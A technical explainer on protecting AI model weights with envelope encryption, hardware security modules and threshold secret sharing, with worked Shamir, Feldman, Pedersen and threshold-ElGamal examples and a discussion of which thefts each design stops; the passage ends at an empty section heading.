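# Threshold cryptography and multi-party key custody for AI model weights

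## What does it mean to put model weights behind a split key?

Threshold cryptography lets several parties hold a key jointly. Each party has one piece of the key, called a share, and a fixed number of parties must cooperate to decrypt a file or sign a message. In a t-of-n threshold, any t of the n shares are enough, but no fewer. Multi-party key custody is the broader practice of arranging people, devices and organisations so that none of them can use a key alone, whether or not the key itself is split. The managers of the internet's root signing key and the custodians of large cryptocurrency holdings work this way. An AI developer can do the same by encrypting a trained model's weights and dividing control of the decryption key, so that no single employee, server or supplier can decrypt them.

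### Weights, checkpoints and the finality of theft

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. To answer a prompt, a computer turns the text into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer by layer, to produce an output. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. Developers save checkpoints at intervals during training so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash. These copies usually include the optimizer's state (the running averages used to calculate the next adjustment to the weights), which makes them several times larger than the weights alone. A developer therefore has many files to guard, spread over disks, backups and data centres.

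RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for its study of weight theft. It focused on the weights because they embody all the data, algorithmic improvements and computing time that went into the model. The computing time reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights can skip all of this and needs only the computing power to run the model, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), and the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal.

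RAND also counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. A company can cancel a stolen password because a server checks it each time it is used, but there is no such check on weights running on somebody else's machine. The stolen copy works as well as the original, without monitoring or usage limits, and its holder can copy it again. Much the same is true of an encrypted copy, though with a delay, because the thief can keep the file for years and wait for the key to leak.

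Encryption suits model weights better than it suits most of what an AI company knows, and no key protects the methods behind the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) contrasts weights, which a company can isolate as a discrete digital object on secured servers, with those methods, which exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

### Data at rest, in transit and in use

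Security engineers distinguish between data at rest on a disk or tape, data in transit across a network, and data in use in the memory of a machine that is computing with it. Encryption protects the first two well, and RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends it for weights in both states, with hardware-based encryption for stored copies.

The third state is the difficult one, because a processor ordinarily needs the actual numbers to multiply them. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on encrypted data, removes that need but is far too slow for a large model. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a result in which a model of about 100 million parameters, running fully encrypted, needed several minutes for a single pass through the network. Frontier models are thousands of times larger. Some processors encrypt the contents of their memory, but they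 still decrypt the numbers to do the arithmetic. A model in service is therefore decrypted somewhere, and a split key controls how it gets decrypted but not what happens to it afterwards.

### Envelope encryption, with a 2 TB example

A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, fills 2 TB. The newsletter item *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 5.6 TB at the same precision. AES-256, the standard cipher for such files, uses a key of 256 bits, or 32 bytes, so the 2 TB file is about 62 billion times as long as its key.

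Envelope encryption, the usual way to organise the keys, encrypts the data with one key and then encrypts that key with another. Here W is the checkpoint, D is the data key that encrypts it, and K is the wrapping key that encrypts D (many manuals call D the data encryption key and K the key encryption key). Under the procedure in Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption*, saving a checkpoint works as follows.

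1. The machine that holds the checkpoint generates a fresh random data key D.
2. It encrypts the checkpoint locally: C = Enc(D, W).
3. It sends D to a key service, which encrypts it under the wrapping key and sends back E = Enc(K, D). This second encryption is what engineers call wrapping.
4. It stores C and E side by side.

The machine must then erase its own copy of D, or the encryption provides little protection. To load the checkpoint, a machine fetches C and E, sends E to the key service to be unwrapped, receives D, and decrypts C with it. K stays inside the key service throughout.

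Google Cloud advises using a new data key for every write, so a leaked data key opens only one checkpoint. Its key service accepts at most 64 KiB per request, so sending the 2 TB file through it would take some 30 million requests, whereas the data key fits in one. GCM, the recommended mode of the cipher, also attaches an authentication tag to the ciphertext. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, explains that the tag exposes any alteration, so a saboteur who changes the stored file cannot pass it off as the original. A developer can change the wrapping key by re-encrypting only the 32-byte data key D, without re-encrypting the 2 TB file.

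One could wrap the wrapping key under a third key, and that one under a fourth, but as AWS points out, at least one key must remain in plaintext to decrypt anything. The secrecy of the 2 TB file, and of every other checkpoint under the same wrapping key, then depends on who can use that last short key.

A developer splits this wrapping key because one set of shares then covers the data keys for every checkpoint. Splitting the file itself would be possible but wasteful, since each share in Shamir's scheme, the classic method of dividing a secret, is as long as the secret. Five shares of a 32-byte key total 160 bytes and fit on five smartcards. Five shares of the 2 TB file would total 10 TB, and under a 3-of-5 threshold, 6 TB would have to be brought together each time the model was loaded. Splitting each data key would take little storage but a lot of work, since each new checkpoint would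 need a new round of shares.

Zhu and colleagues built envelope encryption into a file format for weights. Their format gives every tensor (one block of weights, typically a matrix) its own data key and encrypts all the data keys under one master key. A model with 32 billion parameters needed 707 data keys, which added about 178 KB to the file. Decrypting a tensor of roughly 300 MiB took 0.055 seconds. At that rate, a single machine would decrypt the 2 TB file in about six minutes, although the prototype spent about six times as long copying and converting the data as decrypting it. Zhu and colleagues assume that an attacker has the entire file but no keys. They also assume that the key broker, the service that checks a machine against a policy and then releases the key, is trustworthy, and they don't address how to protect it. Dividing control of the key is one way to rely less on the broker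 being trustworthy.

### What a hardware security module does

The wrapping key is conventionally kept in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without exporting them. If someone pries the casing open or plugs in extra equipment, the device wipes its contents, according to AWS's *How to Remove Single Points of Failure*. Amazon runs a fleet of HSMs behind its key management service. AWS provides no mechanism for exporting a plaintext key from that service, and keys stay in an HSM's memory only for the duration of a request. A policy attached to each key lists who may use it and for what. Changing the HSMs requires several Amazon employees with different roles.

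These measures protect the wrapping key but do much less for the data key, which leaves the HSM whole each time an authorised machine requests it. A thief who copies C and E from a backup and steals the credentials of a machine permitted to load the model can send E to the HSM, receive D and decrypt the checkpoint. Throughout the attack, the wrapping key stays in the HSM, which works as designed. An HSM therefore narrows the problem from controlling who has the key to controlling who can get the device to use it. A quorum, a set of people or devices that must jointly approve an operation, is supposed to solve this second problem.

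In the format of Zhu and colleagues, the broker sends the master key itself to the machine loading the model. After legitimately opening one file, that machine could unwrap any other file under the same master key. A service that returns only the data key limits the loss to one checkpoint.

HSMs also break, so operators keep synchronised copies of a key in several modules at different sites, which gives them more devices to guard.

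### Which thefts a split key prevents

The simplest case is a stolen disk or backup. The thief has C and E but can't read either without the wrapping key. Because the thief can keep the files, protecting the weights requires that fewer than t shares leak for as long as the weights are valuable.

The second threat is a corrupt administrator. The experts RAND consulted agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, and RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes bribery, extortion and planting job candidates. Under a 3-of-5 threshold, a briber has to corrupt three administrators. The third threat is an intruder who takes over one key server. If that server holds one share, the intruder learns nothing about the key and needs to take over two more servers.

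A split key protects model weights only while they are encrypted. An intruder on a machine that has already loaded the model can read the weights from memory without a key. An intruder can also read a forgotten plaintext copy on a researcher's disk; RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways around a security system.

These cases mixed in two breaches at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other firms. Fireworks disclosed the first in early October 2026, after intruders used internal company credentials to get into customer accounts. For a limited set of accounts, the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes the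 second breach, later that month, in which an intruder went through an outside cloud provider, reached Fireworks development machines and ran an unauthorised workload on them. Encryption under a split key would stop a thief who only copied model files from storage from reading them, but it would not protect a model that a development machine had already decrypted. Secrets of the kind stolen in the first breach can include credentials that a key service accepts, and a thief could use one to obtain a data key unless other people must also approve the request.

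Distillation can capture much of a model's value without access to the weights file. Someone sends the model large numbers of questions and trains a second model on the answers. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six Chinese companies that the agencies say have extracted billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests since at least late 2024. The result is an imitation, not the original weights, but it may be good enough for the imitator's purposes. Key custody does not prevent this, because those requests went to models that their owners had decrypted to sell access to them.

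### A divided key and a device with a quorum

The terms "M-of-N" and "quorum" control can refer to two quite different designs, which vendors' manuals do not always distinguish clearly.

In the first arrangement, the wrapping key is divided mathematically into five shares held by five parties, so it is never stored in one piece. In the second, the whole wrapping key is stored inside an HSM, and the HSM's software will not use it until enough people have approved. Amazon's CloudHSM, a service that rents HSMs to customers, works in the second way. A customer can set a quorum value for a key when creating or importing it, and operations such as wrapping, unwrapping or signing with that key then need that many approvals. Each approver has their own signing key, not a piece of the key being protected. AWS describes the approval as at least two users signing a token that accompanies the command.

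Thales HSMs show how the two get confused. Thales' *MofN Secret Sharing (quorum or multi-person access control)* describes real secret splitting, with up to sixteen pieces on separate physical tokens. But the split secret is usually one that logs an officer in to the HSM or permits copying keys between HSMs. The stored wrapping key remains whole inside the HSM, so a buyer would be wrong to conclude from the phrase "split-knowledge secret sharing" in the documentation that no device holds the complete key.

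The quorum design and the divided key have different weaknesses. If a firmware flaw lets an attacker read an HSM's memory, the attacker gets the quorum design's whole wrapping key, however many approvers are required, because only the device's software enforces the threshold. A divided key's threshold does not depend on software, since two shares of a 3-of-5 key contain too little information to rebuild it. A divided key is vulnerable when someone uses it. The simplest method is to bring three shares to one computer and reassemble the key there, but whoever controls that computer can keep the key and decrypt every checkpoint under it from then on. The quorum design avoids this risk because approving the release of one data key does not release the next. Threshold decryption, in which each party computes part of the result with its own share, also avoids it, without relying on a single device.

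Developers can also combine the designs, for example by keeping each share of the wrapping key in a separate HSM. In every version, the machine that loads the model still receives the complete data key.

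## How can a key be divided so that too few shares reveal nothing?

If a 256-bit wrapping key is simply cut into four 64-bit pieces, one for each of four people, each piece reveals a quarter of the key. Someone with no pieces has 2^256 possible keys to try, far more than any computer could get through. One piece cuts the number to 2^192, two pieces to 2^128 and three to 2^64. A cluster that tests ten trillion keys a second would search 2^64 keys in about three weeks, so three dishonest holders could recover the key without the fourth.

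A sound method must ensure that someone with too few shares knows no more about the key than someone with none.

### Splitting with XOR

XOR is an operation on two bits that gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. XORing with the same string of bits twice restores the original. To split a key K between two people, the dealer (the person or machine that divides the key) picks a random string R as long as K, gives R to one person and K XOR R to the other. If K begins 1011 and R begins 0110, the second share begins 1101, and XORing the shares gives 1011 again. R reveals nothing about K because it was chosen independently of K. The second share alone also reveals nothing, because every possible K would produce it with exactly one R, and all values of R were equally likely. For n people, the dealer picks n−1 random strings as the first n−1 shares and XORs them all with K to get the last one.

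The drawback is that recovery needs every share. If one smartcard is lost, neither the key nor any checkpoint encrypted under it can be recovered. The dealer could get a threshold by making a separate XOR split for each group entitled to open the file. A 3-of-5 threshold has ten groups of three, and each person carries six strings because they belong to six of those groups.

The number of locks and keys grows quickly with the size of the group. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. For every group of five, there must be a lock that none of the five can open and to which each of the other six has a key. There are 462 ways to choose five people from eleven, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist carries 252 keys.

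### Shamir's scheme

Two points determine a line, and three points with different x-coordinates determine a parabola (or a line, if they fall on one). In general, t such points determine exactly one polynomial of degree at most t−1. Shamir's scheme uses a polynomial whose value at zero is the secret and gives each holder one other point on it.

1. The dealer picks a prime p larger than the secret s and the number of holders. All arithmetic is modulo p, which means keeping only the remainder after division by p.
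2. The dealer picks t−1 coefficients a₁, …, aₜ₋₁ independently and uniformly at random from 0 to p−1.
3. These define f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹, whose constant term is the secret.
4. Holder i receives the number i and the value f(i), for i = 1 to n. The dealer then erases the polynomial.

Any t holders can recover s by Lagrange interpolation, a formula for the polynomial through given points. They need only the polynomial's value at zero, which is a weighted sum of their shares. The weight λᵢ of holder i's share is the product of j/(j−i) over the other participating holders j. This weight isn't secret, because it depends only on which holders participate.

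Take p = 97, a secret of 42 and a 3-of-5 threshold, and suppose the random coefficients are 17 and 5. Then f(x) = 42 + 17x + 5x², and the shares for x = 1 to 5 are 64, 96, 41, 93 and 58. (The third, for instance, is 42 + 51 + 45 = 138, which leaves 41 modulo 97.)

Suppose holders 1, 3 and 5 meet. Their weights are 15/8, −5/4 and 3/8. Division modulo 97 means multiplying by an inverse: 8 × 85 = 680, which is one more than 7 × 97, so dividing by 8 is the same as multiplying by 85. The weights become 14, 23 and 61, and the holders compute

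14 × 64 + 23 × 41 + 61 × 58 = 5377 = 55 × 97 + 42.

The remainder is the secret, 42.

For a real 256-bit key, the dealer would use a prime above 2^256 or split the key into blocks and share each block separately. The dealer can issue a sixth share later without changing the first five. Shamir recommends setting n = 2t−1, as in 3-of-5. If a fire destroys two shares and a thief copies two of the remaining three, the owner can still recover the key and the thief cannot. George Blakley independently published another threshold scheme in 1979, in which the shares are planes (or their higher-dimensional equivalents) and the secret is the point where they meet.

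### Why two shares out of three reveal nothing

Suppose holders 1 and 3 conspire, so they know that f(1) = 64 and f(3) = 41. For any guess at the secret, exactly one polynomial fits the guess and both shares, so they cannot rule out any guess.

| Guess at the secret | Polynomial that fits shares 1 and 3 | Share 5 would then be |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73x + 88x² | 43 |
| 42 | 42 + 17x + 5x² | 58 |
| 43 | 43 + 48x + 70x² | 93 |
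| 96 | 96 + 42x + 23x² | 8 |

The same is true of the other 93 guesses. The dealer was as likely to draw the coefficients 48 and 70 as 17 and 5, so the conspirators have no reason to prefer 42 to 43.

The general proof works the same way. Let t−1 holders pool their shares, and let s be any candidate secret. The shares and the point (0, s) make t points, and Lagrange's formula gives a polynomial of degree at most t−1 through them. This polynomial is unique, because the difference between two such polynomials would be a nonzero polynomial of degree at most t−1 with t roots, which is impossible modulo a prime. So exactly one choice of the t−1 random coefficients produces the observed shares from s, and the dealer makes that choice with probability 1/pᵗ⁻¹, whatever s is. By Bayes' rule, the shares therefore leave the odds among the candidate secrets unchanged, a property called perfect secrecy.

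The proof depends on two details that an implementer could get wrong. First, the arithmetic must be modular. With ordinary whole numbers, shares 1 and 3 would be 64 and 138, and a conspirator who knew that the coefficients were not negative could work out that the secret is a multiple of 3 between 27 and 54, which leaves ten candidates out of 97. Second, the random coefficients must be allowed to be zero. If the dealer insisted on a true parabola, holders 1 and 3 could rule out 27, because a secret of 27 would lie on a straight line with their two points.

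Perfect secrecy holds however much computing power an attacker has, so two stolen shares of a 3-of-5 key will remain useless even if the thief has a quantum computer or someone makes a mathematical discovery. Only the strength of the cipher protects the encrypted checkpoint, because a thief who has it can still try keys against it.

### Rules richer than a simple count

A developer may want a rule such as "two from security and one from the board". A plain 3-of-7 threshold over four security officers and three board members would not enforce it, since three security officers could open the file without a board member.

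One remedy is to give some people more shares than others. In Shamir's example, a company's president holds three points of the polynomial, each vice-president two and each other executive one, with a threshold of three. Three executives can then sign a cheque, as can a vice-president with one other executive, or the president alone. However, anyone who steals the president's three points can reconstruct the whole key.

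Weights cannot express the rule about security and the board, because a board member's share would have to weigh both more and less than a security officer's. It would have to weigh more because two officers and a board member can recover the key, but three officers cannot. It would have to weigh less because one officer and two board members cannot recover the key either.

Nesting one split inside another solves this. The dealer first splits K by XOR into two strings, A and B, both needed to recover K. The dealer then divides A among the four security officers with a 2-of-4 Shamir scheme and gives each board member a copy of B. Any two officers can rebuild A, but even all four together learn nothing about K without B. The entire board likewise learns nothing about K from B alone. Each person holds a single share. A separate XOR split for each of the 18 permitted trios would enforce the same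 rule, but each officer would have to hold nine strings and each board member six.

Separate XOR splits can enforce any rule under which adding people to a permitted group never makes it forbidden, though often with an impractical number of shares. Shares cannot enforce "unless the auditor objects", because a group that can rebuild the key can do so despite any objection. To have a veto, the auditor must hold a share that every opening requires. Shares also cannot limit a key to certain hours or purposes, which requires a device that holds the key and checks each request. Anyone with a copy of a share can use it, so an officer who has copied a colleague's smartcard counts as two people.

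### What the plain scheme leaves open

Shamir's scheme protects the key only from when the dealer divides it until someone rebuilds it. The dealer sees the whole key before dividing it, and the machine that combines the shares sees it afterwards, so either could keep a copy. Shamir describes a cheque-signing device that accepts three cards and makes a temporary copy of the signing key, which it later destroys. He says the device doesn't need protection against inspection because it stores no secrets. It still needs protection against tampering. Later protocols remove the need for both the dealer and the recombining machine.

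A holder can also submit a false share. Suppose holder 5 in the example submits 59 instead of 58. The share is 1 too high and its weight is 61, so the result is 42 + 61 = 103, or 6 modulo 97. If the machine shows everyone the result, holder 5 can subtract 61 to get the real secret, while the two honest holders have a useless number. An authentication tag on the encrypted data key would show that 6 is wrong, but not whose share was false.

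Bringing in the other two holders helps against one liar, because the four honest shares still lie on one parabola, but it fails against two. If holders 4 and 5 agree to add 6 and 12 to their shares, they submit 2 and 70. Shares 1, 2, 4 and 5 now all fit the polynomial 44 + 14x + 6x², which gives a secret of 44, and the honest holder 3 looks like the liar. The pair can do this without knowing anyone else's share.

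Feldman (1987) points out in *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing* that the dealer can stop such lies by authenticating each share, for example with a digital signature. A signature does not help if the dealer is dishonest or has faulty software. Such a dealer might issue signed shares that don't lie on one polynomial, so that holders 1, 2 and 3 recover one key and holders 3, 4 and 5 recover another. The holders might not discover this until years later, when they need the key to restore a backup.

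### Shares that holders can check

Verifiable secret sharing lets each holder test a share on receipt. In the usual form of Feldman's scheme, the dealer publishes a commitment to each coefficient of the polynomial, a number that fixes the coefficient without stating it. The commitment to the coefficient aⱼ is Aⱼ = g^aⱼ, where g is a public number in a group in which powers are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Reversing them is called the discrete logarithm problem. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so holder i can check the share f(i) against the public values:

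g^f(i) = A₀ × A₁^i × A₂^(i²) × … × Aₜ₋₁^(iᵗ⁻¹).

In the example, g can be 16 with multiplication modulo 389, because the powers of 16 then repeat after exactly 97 steps. The dealer publishes 16^42 = 25, 16^17 = 370 and 16^5 = 221. Holder 5 computes 16^58 = 335 and compares it with 25 × 370^5 × 221^25, which is also 335. A false share of 59 would give 303, so anyone could see that it was wrong. Two holders who collude can't get false shares accepted either, because the machine checks each share separately before combining them. All shares that pass lie on the same polynomial, even if the dealer has unlimited computing power.

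Feldman's scheme gives up perfect secrecy because it publishes A₀ = g^s, a value computed from the secret itself. With numbers this small, anyone can try all 97 exponents and find 42. In a real system the group is too large for this search, but anyone who learned to compute discrete logarithms in it could recover the key without any shares.

Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, keeps it by adding a second random polynomial, r(x), with coefficients bⱼ, and a second public number h. Nobody may know which power of g equals h. The commitments are Eⱼ = g^aⱼ × h^bⱼ, holder i receives both f(i) and r(i), and the check becomes

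g^f(i) × h^r(i) = E₀ × E₁^i × E₂^(i²) × … × Eₜ₋₁^(iᵗ⁻¹).

For every possible secret, exactly one value of b₀ would produce the same E₀, so E₀ reveals nothing about the secret, however powerful the attacker's computer. The shares are twice as long, and the guarantee against cheating is now the conditional one, because a dealer who can express h as a power of g can issue inconsistent shares that pass the check.

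Pedersen also proves that no scheme can offer both guarantees unconditionally if only the dealer sends messages. If even a dealer with unlimited computing power could not issue inconsistent shares, any value that passes the check for the t-th holder would have to lead to the right secret. The other t−1 holders, given enough computing power, could then try values until one passed and use it as the missing share to recover the secret. Schemes in which the holders also exchange messages can avoid this trade-off if enough of the holders are honest.

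Feldman's scheme is the better known of the two. Chen and Lindell (2024) call it popular and, in *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority*, adapt it to cases where most of the participants are corrupt, as three of the five holders of a 4-of-5 key could be. Its weakness matters little for signing keys, because g^s is typically the public key that everyone needs to verify signatures. A symmetric wrapping key K has no public counterpart, so publishing g^K gives attackers a target they would not otherwise have.

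That target may have become easier to attack in late 2026. Many systems use elliptic curves, a family of groups in which discrete logarithms seemed especially hard to compute. A news item by kjfriedo, *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, reports that researchers in Bochum published an algorithm in October that computes these logarithms in less than exponential time. They gave no running time for P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve on which the best earlier methods needed about 2^128 operations. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet.

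Cryptographers disagree about which systems the December announcement concerns. The US National Security Agency gave operators a list of algorithms to look for, from which Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, replies that the agency's earlier guidance already specified larger curves, so the list would look the same without a new attack. The agencies said the discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat", in a statement quoted by Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*.

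A developer dividing a wrapping key can choose Pedersen's commitments without waiting for the answer. An attacker can copy Feldman's commitments today, store them with a stolen checkpoint and wait for a practical attack. With Pedersen's commitments, the same attack would let someone pass off false shares from then on, but it would reveal nothing about the key. For a key that must stay secret for years, that protection justifies using 64-byte shares instead of 32-byte ones.

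## How can a key be made and used without being whole in one place?

The holders of a split key can generate it together, each contributing a random part, so they don't need Shamir's dealer. They also don't need a machine to recombine the key, because each holder can do part of the decryption with their own share and the group can combine only the results. NIST's *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography* explains that the key then stays divided even during the computation.

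### Generating a key together

In distributed key generation, the parties run verifiable secret sharing several times at once, with each party as the dealer in one run. In the simple version, which Pedersen suggested, the parties proceed as follows.

1. Each party j picks a random polynomial fⱼ of degree at most t−1. Its constant term is party j's contribution to the key.
2. Party j privately sends each party i the share fⱼ(i) and publishes Feldman's commitments to the coefficients.
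3. Every party checks the shares it received. If a share from party j fails, the recipient publishes a complaint, and party j must publish the disputed share. The others disqualify party j if it doesn't answer, if the published share also fails, or if t or more parties complain. (When fewer than t parties are corrupt, at least one of those complaints is honest.)
4. Each party adds up its shares from the remaining dealers. The sum is its share of the key, and the key is the sum of the contributions, which nobody computes.

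This works because the sum of polynomials of degree at most t−1 also has degree at most t−1. Suppose five parties generate a 3-of-5 key, with shares modulo 97 and commitments that are powers of 16 modulo 389, as in the earlier examples.

| Party | Polynomial it picks | Share it sends to party 1 | Commitment to its contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 + 30x + 8x² | 49 (keeps it) | 344 |
| 2 | 60 + 5x + 90x² | 58 | 180 |
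| 3 | 25 + 71x + 14x² | 13 | 142 |
| 4 | 83 + 22x + 40x² | 48 | 112 |
| 5 | 57 + 83x + 47x² | 90 | 337 |
| Combined | 42 + 17x + 5x² | 64 | 25 |

The combined polynomial is the one from the earlier example, so party 1 again holds the share 64, but this time no machine has computed the secret 42. Anyone can compute the public key, 16^42 = 25, by multiplying the five commitments. If parties 1 and 2 conspire, they know their own contributions but only two points on each of the other three polynomials.

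The parties are programs on servers, and the guarantee assumes that different people control them, because an administrator who can log in to all five servers can collect all five shares. *MPC-based key management* (Pagter, 2020) describes control over the separate components as fundamental but often ignored.

### Influencing the key without learning it

*Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* (Gennaro et al., 2007) shows that an attacker who controls a few parties can bias the key that Pedersen's protocol produces. Suppose party 1 wants the public key to be an even number. It deliberately sends party 2 a false share, and party 2 complains. All the commitments are public by then, so party 1 can compute that the key will be 25 with its contribution and 302 without it. Because 302 is even, party 1 ignores the complaint and lets the others disqualify it. If the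 key with its contribution had been even, it would have answered with the correct share and stayed in. Party 1 gets two chances at an even key instead of one, so it succeeds about three times in four.

The attacker doesn't learn the private key this way, because the honest parties' contributions are still secret. The attack mainly undermines security proofs, which typically assume that every key was equally likely. Some proofs hold without that assumption, and Gennaro and colleagues found that Pedersen's protocol is secure enough for threshold Schnorr signatures, a common type of joint signature.

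The repair makes the parties commit to their contributions before anyone can see how those contributions affect the key. The parties first deal their shares with Pedersen's hiding commitments, settle all complaints and fix the list of contributors. Each contributor then publishes g raised to its contribution. If one refuses or publishes a false value, the others pool their shares to reconstruct its contribution and include it anyway. The repair requires extra communication.

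Katz notes in *Round-Optimal Fully Secure Distributed Key Generation* that most recent protocols still let a single corrupt party either bias the key or prevent the others from generating one. The paper also proves that no one-round protocol can rule out bias. A developer rarely generates a wrapping key, so a few extra rounds hardly matter.

### Wrapping a data key with threshold ElGamal

In ElGamal public-key encryption, anyone with the public key y = g^s can encrypt, but decryption requires the private key s, which the holders can keep as separate shares. A machine that saves a checkpoint wraps the data key D as follows.

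1. It picks a random number r and computes c = g^r and the mask m = y^r.
2. It hashes m into a 256-bit key and encrypts D with that key.
3. It stores c and the encrypted D next to the checkpoint, then erases r, m and D.

Someone who knows s can recover the mask as c^s, because (g^r)^s equals (g^s)^r. In the threshold version, holder i uses its share sᵢ to compute the partial decryption dᵢ = c^(sᵢ). The combining machine raises each dᵢ to that holder's Lagrange weight λᵢ and multiplies the results. The weighted sum of the shares is s, so the product is c^s.

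With public key 25 and r = 10, c = 16^10 = 216 and the mask is 25^10 = 164. Holders 1, 3 and 5, with shares 64, 41 and 58, return 216^64 = 335, 216^41 = 80 and 216^58 = 272. Their weights are 14, 23 and 61 as before, so the combining machine recovers the mask by computing 335^14 × 80^23 × 272^61 = 164. It then has the mask for this data key but neither the private key nor any share, because extracting a share from a partial decryption means solving a discrete logarithm.

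The bias in Pedersen's protocol does little harm to this scheme. Let a be the sum of the corrupt parties' contributions and y_H the public key that the honest contributions alone would produce. Then y = y_H × g^a, and the mask is y_H^r × c^a. An attacker who knows a and could find masks under the biased key could therefore divide them by c^a to find masks under the unbiased key y_H.

### Checking the parts and delivering the result

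A corrupt holder can send a wrong part and spoil the result. To prevent this, each holder attaches a proof that its part contains the same exponent as a public value, Yᵢ = g^(sᵢ), which anyone can compute from the commitments. In the usual method, the Chaum–Pedersen proof, the holder picks a random w and publishes A = g^w and B = c^w. A hash of all the public values gives a challenge e, which the holder cannot choose, and the holder answers with z = w + e·sᵢ. The combining machine accepts the part if

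g^z = A × Yᵢ^e and c^z = B × dᵢ^e.

If holder 5 picks w = 7 and the challenge is 3, the answer is 7 + 3 × 58 = 84 modulo 97. Both sides of the first equation then equal 236, and both sides of the second equal 55. The random w keeps the answer from revealing the share. With a 3-of-5 key and at most two corrupt holders, there are always three valid parts.

The holders also need to know which checkpoint they are opening. An intruder who wants the mask for 216 can multiply 216 by 16^3 and submit the result, 150, which matches no stored file. The holders' parts combine to 157, which the intruder divides by 25^3 = 65 to get the mask, 164. Holders should therefore answer only for values on an authenticated list of checkpoints, or require a proof that links the request to one of them.

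The simplest way to deliver the key only to a chosen machine is for each holder to encrypt its part to that machine's public key. The machine then combines the parts itself, and the servers that relay them learn nothing. Alternatively, the machine can use the intruder's trick legitimately. It picks a random k, submits c × g^k with a proof that it knows k, and lets any untrusted server combine the holders' answers. The combined result contains an extra factor, y^k, which only the machine can remove.

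### Threshold symmetric encryption

Symmetric ciphers such as AES lack the algebraic structure needed to combine partial results into a whole one. *DiSE* (Agrawal, Mohassel and colleagues, 2018) gave the first formal treatment of distributed symmetric encryption. It uses a distributed pseudorandom function, a keyed function with random-looking outputs that any t holders can compute together. The machine that encrypts a data key makes a commitment to it, asks the holders for the function's value at that commitment, and masks the data key with that value. To decrypt, a machine submits the same commitment and receives the same value, which it uses to unmask the data key.

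One way to build the function uses only ordinary AES keys. For a 3-of-5 threshold there are ten keys, each held by three people, so each person holds six. The function's value is the XOR of the AES outputs under all ten keys. Any three holders have all ten keys between them, but any two lack one. As the group grows, the number of keys rises as fast as the number of locks on Shamir's cabinet. For larger groups, a second construction raises a hash of the input to the power of the shared secret, as in threshold ElGamal. Each holder has only one share, but security again depends on discrete logarithms being hard to compute.

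Threshold symmetric encryption needs t holders to encrypt as well as to decrypt, whereas an ElGamal public key lets a training machine save checkpoints with no holder online. This difference matters more than computing time, because either method processes only the data key. If a run saves every ten minutes, people cannot approve each save, so the holders' servers must answer automatically. *HiSE* (Dey, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 refinement that lets a privileged client encrypt many records after one exchange with the key servers, though every decryption still needs its own exchange. That suits checkpoints, which developers write far more often than they load.

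Mukherjee (2020), in *Adaptively secure Threshold Symmetric-key Encryption*, extended the security analysis to attackers who choose which holders to corrupt during the attack. This matters for checkpoints because an attacker can spend years choosing targets.

### Why decryption protects less than signing

In threshold signing, the output is safe to publish. A Schnorr signature contains the number z = r + e·s, where s is the private key, r is a one-time random number and e depends on the message. Each holder contributes rᵢ + e·λᵢ·sᵢ, where rᵢ and sᵢ are the holder's shares of r and s, and λᵢ is a public coefficient. These contributions add up to z. Barring flaws in the protocol or the software, the whole key never appears anywhere, and a thief who intercepts the signature can use it only for the message the holders approved.

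Threshold decryption keeps the wrapping key divided, but its output must also be kept secret. Some machine receives a usable data key and then the decrypted weights. A thief who copies that 32-byte data key and has or can get the encrypted file can decrypt that checkpoint from then on without asking any holder of a wrapping-key share.

The holders could in principle keep the data key divided as well and decrypt the checkpoint jointly. They would have to run a joint computation for each of the 125 billion AES blocks in a 2 TB file. Even then, the machine running the model would need the decrypted weights.

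Threshold decryption limits a break-in to one checkpoint, because the intruder needs t holders to cooperate again to decrypt the next. A developer can reduce the loss further by encrypting each piece of a model under its own key. When 64 machines share the work of running a 2 TB model, each needs about 31 GB of the weights, so the holders could release to each machine only the keys for its part. An intruder on one machine would get a sixty-fourth of the model. Separate keys require separate approvals or a strict policy for each piece, since a single master key like the one Zhu and colleagues use would undo the separation. They also don't protect against an intruder who controls the software that manages all 64 machines, because the machines together must hold the whole model to run it.

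Short-lived grants have a similar limit. A grant that expires after an hour stops a thief from using a stolen credential the next day, and it forces a restarted machine to request a new grant. It does not erase a data key that the machine has already received. The developer can re-encrypt the stored checkpoint under a new data key, but the old key still decrypts any copy of the earlier file.

### NIST's call for threshold schemes

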